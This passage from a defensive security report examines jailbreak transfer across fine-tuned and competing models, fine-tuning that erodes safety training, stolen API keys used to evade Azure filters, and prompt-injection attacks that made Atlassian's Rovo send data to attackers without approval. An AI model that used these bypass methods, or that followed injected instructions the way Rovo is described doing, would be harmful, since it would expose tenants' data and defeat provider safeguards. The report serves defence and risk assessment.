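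The researchers designed their own method for transfer. They used four of the tuned versions to learn which jailbreaks survive tuning, then tested the resulting prompts on the fifth. This was possible because the base model's internal activity already indicated which prompts would transfer. For versions of Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted transfer with about 75% accuracy or better from roughly the fifteenth layer onward.

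The table shows results for four of the base models. Each figure is the percentage of all prompts that worked on both the base model and a tuned version, averaged over the five tuned versions. The true transfer rates are at least as high, because the total includes any prompts that failed on the base model.

| Base model | Zou and colleagues' method | Method designed for transfer | Same, with a safety reminder in the instructions | Same, with the base model secretly rearranged before tuning |
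|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 23.4 |

Tuning gave some accidental protection against the older method. When Tan and colleagues ran that method directly on the tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 47.4% of the time, about twice as often as when they created the prompts on the base model and reused them on the tuned versions. But prompts designed to transfer succeeded more often than either, and the attacker didn't need the tuned model to create them. Tuning therefore seems to disrupt jailbreaks that weren't designed to transfer, without removing the underlying weakness.

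Prompts built on the wrong base model usually did worse than prompts built on the right one, though many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Llama 2 13B was the poorest source model, and prompts built on it succeeded about 37% of the time on average against versions of other base models. A widely circulated jailbreak, handwritten without knowledge of the base model, worked at most 9% of the time.

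To apply the defence in the last column, whoever tunes the model first secretly reorders and rescales parts of the base model in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. The attacker's public copy then no longer matches the model inside the product. A platform that hosts an open model could do this, but one that rents a closed model could not, because it does not have the weights.

Renting a closed model also keeps the weights from the attacker, whereas the figures in the table all assume that the attacker has them. The figures are therefore most relevant to a platform built on an open-weight model such as Llama. For a tuned closed model, they show that tuning doesn't guarantee safety, but they can't be used to estimate the risk.

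### Why related models fail together

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when a jailbreak would transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests into 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean of the ten scores, and its success as the highest score.

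They also measured how alike any two models are inside, using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 prompts whose points lay closest. Let *G* be a model's full set of prompt-and-neighbour pairs. The similarity of models A and B is then

|*G*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>B</sub>| ÷ |*G*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *G*<sub>B</sub>|

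or the pairs both models produce divided by the pairs either produces. If each model produced only four pairs and they had three in common, there would be five different pairs in all and the similarity would be 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

Across all 380 pairings, counting both directions, a jailbreak's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not guarantee safety.

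To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, without asking the imitated model any harmful questions, and used the imitator's own refusals to keep it cautious. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated, and the same happened in two other pairings.

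This is good evidence that jailbreaks exploit ways of representing text that models share, as well as gaps in each company's safety training. It also fits Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT. A tenant's tuned model should closely resemble its base model, so the two probably share many weaknesses.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

Tuning every weight in a large model for every tenant would be expensive, and the platform would have to store and run a full copy for each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the shared weights and training a small add-on called an adapter.

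Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Let *W* be one of these, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as *W*, and the tuned model behaves as though its weights were

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent changes the adapter can make. Larkdesk could keep one copy of *W* in memory and apply the courier's *BA* to the courier's requests and the university's *BA* to the university's requests.

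The adapter changes what the model does but leaves every number in *W* unchanged. The provider's classifiers, the platform's instructions and the tools also stay the same unless someone changes them separately.

A change as small as LoRA tuning does little to stop a jailbreak from transferring. When Tan and colleagues tuned models with LoRA, 66–85% of their prompts worked on both the base model and the tuned version, compared with 62–83% when they tuned all the weights. LoRA was no better than full tuning at stopping the attack on any of the eight base models, though the rates differed by at most four percentage points. Further training on human preferences helped somewhat more, lowering the range to 54–76%.

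### How a tenant's tuning can weaken safeguards

Tuning can also make a model less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence for text models. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, reduced refusals, and tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples jailbroke a model. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo a model's safety training for less than $200.

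Even a small adapter can weaken a model's refusals because they may depend on very little. Angell and colleagues cite research on several open models in which refusal depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists related explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a sparse set of weights. Ordinary tuning can accidentally disrupt something so concentrated, but it is much less likely to fix a jailbreak by accident, since a courier's old tickets contain nothing that would train the model to resist one.

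Tuning on harmless data does not always weaken a model's refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA tuning on such data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. But when explicit harmful examples made up 5% of the data, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time. A LoRA variant designed to preserve safety training reduced the success rate only to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

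The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internals and found that tuning on them damaged safety. A tenant could not easily spot such examples by reading its tickets. A provider that screens tuning data could also miss deliberate tampering, because Halawi and colleagues found a way to encode harmful training examples so that each one looks innocent.

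Some methods try to protect the safeguards during tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its safety training to find the changes that matter for safety, then adjusts an adapter that departs too far from them. SafeLoRA needs both sets of weights, so a platform that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider to do something similar.

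If the courier's tuning weakens the safeguards in its own adapter, only requests that use that adapter are affected. If Larkdesk saves money by training one adapter on everyone's tickets, any weakening would affect all three tenants, and one tenant could lower the safeguards for the other two by supplying a small share of harmful examples.

### From one provider to another

Two large public competitions offer evidence on whether a rival's model would resist the same attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Models from the same provider tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and the organisers warned that they could fail together. A fallback to an older model from the same provider, like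 the one Anthropic used for Fable 5, may therefore be a smaller change than it appears.

Dziemian and colleagues ran the later competition, which covered only prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on the same 13 models and two others. The attacks worked most often on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and least often on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5%).

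Those averages don't show that attacks transferred far more often from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked 25–64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that to beat strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weaker model.

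The direction of the effect is convincing because the earlier competition found it too. The exact percentages are less so, partly because only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model to the next, which would make transfer look more common than it is for an attack built on one model alone.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found far less transfer. People competing for prizes tried to make a simulated bank's assistant pay someone its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed their attempts on 14 current models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model when replayed in full. Of these, 33 beat one model, 28 beat two, and none beat more than five.

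These counts imply that an attack that worked on one model also worked, on average, on about a tenth of the other thirteen. Most of the successes came from one group of attacks, which used a false record to make it look as if the bank had already approved the recipient. This trick worked on seven of the fourteen models. The low rate is encouraging, but it mostly reflects how one trick transferred between models in one simulated bank. Uchibeke concludes that changing models would probably stop a known attack without giving any general protection.

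Both competitions tested agents that use tools. For jailbreaks that aim at forbidden answers, *ICON* (2026) and *JailBound* (2026) report very different rates:

| Paper | Model used to build the attack | Model tested | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92.3% |
| *ICON* | GPT-4o | Qwen-max | 67.9% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% |
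| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

The two papers use different methods and test questions, so their rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the competitions. The highest rates are for attacks that had already beaten a Claude model, and the lowest is for attacks built on a small open model and tried on a Claude model. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), researchers built 40 attacks on an open model and tried them on commercial ones. Claude Opus refused 26 outright and Claude Sonnet 25, while the models from OpenAI and Google each refused between zero and four.

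SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported that one way of hiding malicious instructions had worked outside the laboratory against both Grok and Google's Gemini.

If a platform keeps a competing model as a backup, a bypass that works on the stronger of the two models will often work on the weaker one too, but a bypass found on the weaker model may well not work on the stronger one.

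### Tenants' own instructions and filters

Larkdesk can also give each tenant its own instructions on the same model. The competitions tested a similar setup, because each scenario gave an agent a different job and different rules. In the earlier competition, one template with minor changes caused violations in 45–58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models. In the later one, Dziemian and colleagues found a template that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

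Different instructions stop some attacks from carrying over, perhaps in about half of cases for an unusually versatile attack. This is too unreliable to count as separation between tenants. An attacker can also keep trying, and in the earlier competition attackers got most agents to break their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, adding a safety reminder to the instructions lowered the attack's success rate by only two to five percentage points. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text stopped none of their prompts because they read naturally.

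A better filter would be separate from the model and check the content of requests or answers. Angell and colleagues favour such classifiers because a weakness in the main model's representations would not necessarily disable them. *ICON* attributes the lower rate on Qwen-max to filtering specific to that model, but this is a guess, because the system is closed.

How well filters stop a jailbreak from carrying over between tenants depends on whether the filters really differ. If the courier and the university use the same classifier at different settings, a jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless will pass both. If the university obtained its filter elsewhere, the attacker would at least have to find a second bypass.

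Checking a model's actions can work better than checking its text. Uchibeke replayed the bank attacks with a program that compared each payment with a list of allowed recipients before the money moved. In 68,970 matched trials, the models made 105 forbidden payments without the program and none with it. The models attempted payments about as often in both conditions, so the attacks still affected them about as much, but the program blocked the forbidden payments. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of software, but the outcome is easy to verify because it depends only on where the money went. The program would not help against a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.

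### Why a published rate may not apply

Every rate here depends on which models and test questions the researchers chose and how they scored the answers. Tan and colleagues used small open models and 100 requests. Dziemian and colleagues took more of their attacks from weak models than from strong ones, which lowers the average for a model like Opus 4.5. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judging models often exaggerate transfer by counting any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful.

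None of these experiments took a jailbreak from one tenant of a commercial platform and tried it on another, with the provider's classifiers running and each tenant's own settings in place. Larkdesk's customers would most like to know how often a jailbreak carries over under those conditions.

The results also become outdated quickly. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, with newer attacks and models.

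Closed providers can change their safeguards without releasing a new model or telling anyone. Anthropic announced its changes to Fable 5's classifiers, but a tester who tried the same jailbreak in June, July and late August would still have faced three different sets of safeguards under one model name. Larkdesk could measure its own transfer rate by rerunning known bypasses on each tenant's configuration, but it would have to repeat the test regularly because the provider might not tell it about changes.

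## Stolen customer accounts and resold access to jailbroken models

A jailbreak that works on many customers' accounts is also useful to anyone who can steal one of those accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of doing this as a business, using accounts stolen from Azure OpenAI customers. Microsoft does not suggest that those customers took part in the jailbreak.

### The case against Storm-2139

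Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, named four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its filings are one side's allegations in a civil case.

The case involved API keys, which are long random strings that programs send with each request to identify the customer's account. Azure accepts requests from anyone who has a valid key. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

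In its complaint, Microsoft acknowledges that it does not know exactly how the thieves obtained every key. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a post about the amended complaint, Microsoft wrote that members of the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources. Programmers sometimes expose a key by accident when they leave it in code they publish. Microsoft also found that at least one defendant had a history on a website that trades in data from breaches.

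According to Microsoft, some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access at various prices, and users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Three of the accused users appear to have broken in without making anything that Microsoft prohibits, so a stolen key was apparently useful even without a jailbreak.

Microsoft alleges that the group got past several of Azure's safeguards. Microsoft vets customers before giving them access, but the group's requests appeared to come from customers it had already approved. Azure is designed to deliver images only to an address the customer has chosen, but the group's software redirected them. Azure's filters used classifiers to check for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and the service rewrote image prompts to make them safer. The group's software tried to prevent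 the rewriting and detected which prompts the filters had rejected. Microsoft says that knowing which prompts were rejected helped the group work out how to get around the filters.

Abuse monitoring did not end the activity quickly either. Microsoft noticed it in late July 2024, but according to the complaint, the fraud lasted from 26 July to at least 17 September. Microsoft does not explain why it continued for more than seven weeks. It says the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them.

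Requests made with a stolen key probably run under the customer's safety settings. Azure lets customers adjust some filters, gives certain approved customers full control of them, and lets some turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring. Someone who stole a key from one of those customers would face fewer checks. Microsoft does not say whether this happened, and it does not accuse the group of reading any customer's data.

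Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), records that a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025. Soon afterwards, some members of the group emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and some posted the lawyers' names and photographs online. Microsoft is also seeking damages under computer-fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws. One of its copyright claims covers at least 2,500 acts of circumvention at $200 to $2,500 each, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million.

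Little seems to have happened in public since. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The company's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, calls the group FizzDogg and reports that the seizure cut off its income. It mentions no arrests or prison sentences in this case, though it mentions arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another.

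### Kriminal and its rented models

Kriminal, a similar service, advertises an AI without restrictions for $12.99 to $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on 19 August that the security company ThreatDown had tied the service to Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Nobody has shown that Kriminal steals its access.

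The best evidence in ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* is the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code lists suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators can top up their credit. It lists Grok as the main engine for all conversations and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, as the route to models from Mistral and Meta.

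This is good evidence of how the operators set up the service, but it is not a record of requests reaching SpaceXAI. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4, although the code lists versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive. Its finding that Kriminal adds one block of jailbreak instructions to every request is also based on text the chatbot gave when asked. The site also offers Claude, but the code does not show where that access comes from.

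ThreatDown's conclusion that Kriminal pays for its models is also an inference, though a reasonable one given the links to billing pages. The service may be small, since its own figures of over 18,400 messages and over 2,300 active users come to about eight messages per user.

Others had sold access this way before. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool on a crime forum in February 2025 that also appeared to be Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

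| | Storm-2139, as Microsoft alleges | Kriminal, as far as ThreatDown could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Account at the provider | Stolen from several Azure customers | Apparently the operators' own |
| Who pays for the model | The customers whose keys the group stole | The operators, presumably from subscriptions |
| Whom the provider would suspect first | The customers | The operators |
| What would cut off access | New keys for every affected customer | Closure of the operators' accounts at each supplier |

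### How one jailbreak spreads across accounts

In both cases, someone found a way past the safeguards and sold it to people who might not have been able to do so themselves. The sellers can replace an account more easily than a jailbreak. If Microsoft cancels one customer's key, the same method may work with another customer's, because both use the same model and much the same filters. Microsoft expects the defendants to resume if they get more keys. It also alleges that one of them adapted the group's software for Google's cloud, using what appear to be stolen Google credentials.

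API keys are easy for criminals to find. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines data that criminals stole from 5,871 infected computers and released on 2 August 2026. The data included dozens of valid API keys and thousands of session tokens (which keep a user logged in) for large technology and AI companies. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

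Gateways are an obvious target because they hold keys for whole platforms. Zorz (2026) reported in November, in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*, that attackers had used a flaw in the Microsoft gateway service to steal credentials customers had stored there. A platform that used the service to reach its models could have stored its model keys there.

The account holder bears the cost. Microsoft alleges that the group knew it would run down the balances of paying customers. The account holder also comes under suspicion, because Azure's abuse monitoring analyzes each customer's pattern of requests. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend the customer's access. Nothing in the complaint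 suggests that Microsoft suspended the victims in this case.

A victim may have little evidence to defend itself with. The security company Permiso investigated the abuse of several organisations' AWS accounts and found that none had switched on full logging of model use, so the organisations could not see what the intruders had asked for. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that Permiso then left one of its own keys on GitHub as bait, with logging on, and that a sexual chat service was using it within minutes.

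If someone stole Larkdesk's only key, all three tenants would share an account with the thief. Larkdesk could cancel the key, but its assistant would then stop working for everyone until Larkdesk installed a new one.

### What a provider can see

An ordinary user can put a platform in the same position without stealing anything. When the student's jailbreak arrives under Larkdesk's key, the provider may be unable to tell whether it came from one student, many users or Larkdesk itself. Kriminal's traffic would look much the same. The provider would be right to close Kriminal's whole account, because its operators are selling the jailbreak, but wrong to close Larkdesk's.

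OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out when a whole organisation can lose access. The process currently covers suspicious biological and chemical activity. A classifier sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. The text still names GPT-5, although the code examples beside it use a GPT-6.1 model.

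OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates as high or critical for cybersecurity risk. If a platform labels each request with the user who made it, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, access "may be temporarily revoked for the entire organization." An organisation that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for its access back before the seven-day period ends.

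OpenAI may suspend customers with zero data retention in the same way, and may also block their individual requests, which can cut off an answer partway through.

### How a platform can confine a suspension

#### A project for each tenant

Larkdesk could start by giving each tenant its own project, OpenAI's name for a subdivision of an account. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes how each project can have its own members, keys and spending limit. If someone stole the university's key, Larkdesk could cancel it without cutting off the dentists or the courier. Larkdesk would also know which tenant's key the thief had used.

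Separate projects may not protect the other tenants from OpenAI's enforcement. The company's published rules allow it to cut off a user or an organisation, but do not mention cutting off a single project.

#### An identifier for each user

Those rules give a platform a reason to identify its users. A safety identifier is a fixed string unique to each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns the text into a random-looking string, and the same text always gives the same string.

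Suppose the university requires students to log in before they chat. The process would then go roughly like this:

1. Larkdesk hashes the student's email address and gets, say, 7f3a9c.
2. It sends 7f3a9c with each of the student's requests.
3. OpenAI flags several of them and warns Larkdesk about 7f3a9c.
4. Larkdesk looks up 7f3a9c in its own records, finds the student's account and suspends it.
5. If Larkdesk does nothing, OpenAI can block 7f3a9c and leave the other users alone.

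OpenAI does not need the student's name. A plain hash is weak protection, though, because anyone with a list of the university's email addresses could hash them all and look for a match. Larkdesk can prevent this by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it.

Larkdesk also has to send the identifier through every interface it uses, because OpenAI does not carry identifiers over from one interface to another. If Larkdesk added image generation and forgot to include identifiers, OpenAI would receive those requests without one. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes the use of identifiers with Anthropic and Meta too.

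Identifiers help much less when a key is stolen, because the thief writes the requests and can attach any identifier or none. If Larkdesk always sends an identifier, a request without one would at least look suspicious.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit can stop a thief that an identifier misses. OpenAI offers two similarly named controls. An alert sends a notification while requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes them fail, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. Project budgets used to work only as alerts, as a user pointed out in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, so a platform that set a budget then may have less protection than it expects.

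Whether a spending limit applies to one project or the whole organisation affects how many customers a thief can cut off. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, an organisation's limit covers all its projects, while a project's limit covers only its own traffic. Suppose Larkdesk sets monthly project limits of $400 each for the dentists and the courier, and $200 for the university. A thief with the university's key could spend about $200 before the university's assistant stopped, and the other two assistants would keep working. If Larkdesk instead had only a $1,000 limit for the organisation, the thief could use it up and stop all three.

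Spending limits do not restrict what the model produces, so they would not stop a student from getting one forbidden answer for a few cents.

#### Suspension of one user

Larkdesk would do better to suspend an abusive user itself than to wait for OpenAI. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier it has blocked under its biology and chemistry rules. If the classifier wrongly flagged a toxicology student, Larkdesk could restore the student's access only by issuing a new identifier. A real abuser would also want a new identifier, so Larkdesk would need to be confident that the block was a mistake before issuing one.

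### Privacy and changing identifiers

Hashing hides a user's name, but a stable identifier lets the provider link all of that person's requests over months. A receptionist's requests might reveal a work schedule, and one may eventually include the receptionist's name. Without identifiers, the provider would receive the same text but would find it harder to sort by person.

The best reply is that the provider already receives most of the sensitive information in the text itself, and that the identifier gives other users a better chance of keeping their access. For a platform with thousands of tenants, sending identifiers seems worthwhile. A platform with a few tenants who handle very sensitive matters might reasonably decide otherwise. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them.

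Abusers can also change identifiers. A blocked user may open a new account, and the session ID that OpenAI suggests sending for visitors who have not logged in may change with each visit. OpenAI tells platforms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It suggests requiring a login, perhaps linked to an existing account elsewhere, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

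How well this works depends on the tenant. The university can tie each identifier to a student account, and students cannot easily get a second one. The dental chain can't reasonably require proof of identity from people asking about its opening hours. It could instead limit what anonymous visitors can do, for example by capping message length or choosing replies from a prepared set, both of which OpenAI recommends.

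These measures make changing identifiers slower and more expensive, which may give Larkdesk enough time to find the abuser. The other tenants remain at risk. OpenAI warns that even when a platform sends identifiers, repeated violations can lead to "losing access for your entire organization." If someone kept returning to the dentists' chat window under new session IDs, the courier could still lose its assistant.

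## Prompt injection in Atlassian Rovo and the limits set by user permissions

A stolen platform key lets an attacker use the platform's model, but hijacking the platform's assistant through prompt injection may also expose a tenant's data, because the assistant can read whatever the employee using it can read. In August 2026, two security companies separately reported attacks of this kind on Rovo, the AI assistant of the Australian software company Atlassian. Rovo searches Atlassian's Jira, where businesses track tasks, and Confluence, where they write internal documents. Customers can also connect it to more than 50 other services, such as Slack, Google Drive and Microsoft 365.

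### A file and a link

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that uses a document containing hidden instructions. An employee finds the document online, uploads it to Rovo and asks the assistant to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as the employee asked, then follows the hidden instructions and sends what it found to the attacker's website without asking anyone for approval. An employee who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested ticket changes.

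PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News, a security news site, objects that the employee still has to give Rovo the file and ask for something. But PromptArmor says the injected instructions could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected service, so the employee would not always have to upload anything.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that began when a signed-in employee clicked a link. The link opened a Rovo chat that already contained the attacker's instructions, and Rovo carried them out as though the employee had typed them. One of Rovo's built-in agents, meant for web research, then sent the data out. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that Varonis took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data in its demonstrations.

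Varonis says the attack needed no jailbreak, though in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter*, the record of the flaw on the vulnerability-reporting site Bugcrowd, a researcher who uses the name loacker describes wording the request indirectly so that the model would not refuse it. Either way, finding a page and opening a web address are ordinary work for Rovo, so a safety classifier would have had little to detect.

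| | File | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Atlassian responded | 25 May 2026, with a case number | 6 January 2026, with a $6,000 reward |
| Atlassian fixed the flaw | No confirmed fix | 8 July 2026 |
| Researchers published a full account | 5 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |

PromptArmor wrote to Atlassian again on 4 June and 29 July and received no answer. PromptArmor reported that the file attack still worked when it published its findings, four weeks after Atlassian fixed the link. Atlassian does not appear to have announced a fix for the file attack since. Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in additional ones, and that this class of attack affects AI systems across the industry.

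Neither disclosure reported that anyone had used either technique against a real organisation. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because PromptArmor's attack left nothing visible in the chat, and the link attack left an audit trail that looked like ordinary research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

### How many tenants were exposed and how much each attack could take

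Both flaws were in software that Atlassian runs for all its cloud customers. The malicious link didn't have to specify the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's servers would send anyone who clicked it to their default organisation. An attacker could therefore have sent the same link to employees of many companies.

The researchers did not test a range of tenants, so the claim that nearly all were exposed is an inference from the shared design. The inference is fairly safe because Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* describes Rovo as available to everyone in an organisation on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. The exceptions would have been organisations that had turned it off and those in Atlassian's government cloud, which does not offer Rovo.

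Sharing a language model had little to do with these attacks. According to Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly*, Rovo sends each request to one of several models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and some that Atlassian hosts itself. Eligible Enterprise customers can ask to use only the models Atlassian hosts, which keeps their data away from outside model providers, but they would presumably still have had the same chat window and much the same tools. Neither research team names the model that followed the team's instructions or gives a success rate, although Varonis says that one click was usually enough.

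What each attack could take was much more limited. In the notation used earlier for safe searches, *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit means that the access policy lets user *u* read document *d*. If the permission checks work, an attack on *u* can take at most

*L*(*u*) = {*d* : *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit and the assistant can reach *d*}

An attack on several users can take at most all the data that any of them has permission to access. This limit does not include the number of exposed tenants, which depends on who uses the flawed software.

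Suppose Larkdesk had a flaw like RovoBlast. A receptionist at the dental chain can read 600 tickets, a clerk at the courier 2,000 and an administrator at the university 15,000. The flaw exposes all three tenants. If only the receptionist clicks the link, the attacker gets at most 600 tickets, all belonging to the dental chain. If all three people click, the maximum is 17,600.

If the university restricted its administrator to one department's 1,500 tickets, the total would fall to 4,100, but the flaw would still expose three tenants. Larkdesk could instead repair the flaw, which would end the exposure of all three without changing anyone's permissions.

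The Rovo flaws resemble a common bypass in that one method could work on many tenants, but each successful use also exposed some of a tenant's data. They did not cause a cross-tenant breach, because the attacker never reached one customer's data through another's account.

#### When one victim's access is worth more than it seems

Employees can often read more than they need for their work. A post on Atlassian Community, the company's user forum, calls this "permission sprawl" and warns that an assistant speeds up the resulting disclosure. Someone with access to 15,000 tickets might look at 50 in a month, but an assistant under an attacker's control can search the rest within minutes.

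Some documents also give access to other systems. In one of loacker's demonstrations, Rovo revealed a private API key that someone had left on a Confluence page. An attacker with such a key might be able to enter a system that the victim had no permission to use, so the formula limits which documents leave the platform but not what the attacker can do with them.

Automated agents may increase the loss. When an automation rule starts a Rovo agent, the agent uses the permissions of an account that the rule specifies. If that account belongs to a senior administrator, instructions hidden in a routine ticket might reach far more data than the usual ticket handler could see. Neither research team reported testing this.

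### Permission checks that worked as Atlassian intended

Atlassian promises that Rovo honours all existing permissions. Pieterse (2025), a trust analyst at the company, wrote in *Evaluating Rovo?* that Rovo's agents can operate only within the permissions of the person using them. The two attacks are consistent with these promises because, as The Hacker News pointed out, the researchers took data that the victim could already reach and did not demonstrate a way around tenant-wide permissions.

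Permission checks do not cover who wrote a request or where the text goes afterwards. An employee who reads a confidential page normally decides whether to pass it on, but here Rovo passed it on without the employee knowing.

User permissions limit a prompt injection to one victim's data only if the platform's tools identify the user and tenant from the login, not from values the model supplies.

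Atlassian describes Rovo's security most fully in a white paper, which it distributes through a portal that may require a non-disclosure agreement. Cross, the company's chief information security officer, summarises the second edition in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*. He writes that customers' data is "not exposed across customers" because of permission checks, tenant isolation and agreements with model providers. The white paper also covers how Atlassian detects prompt injection and unusual access.

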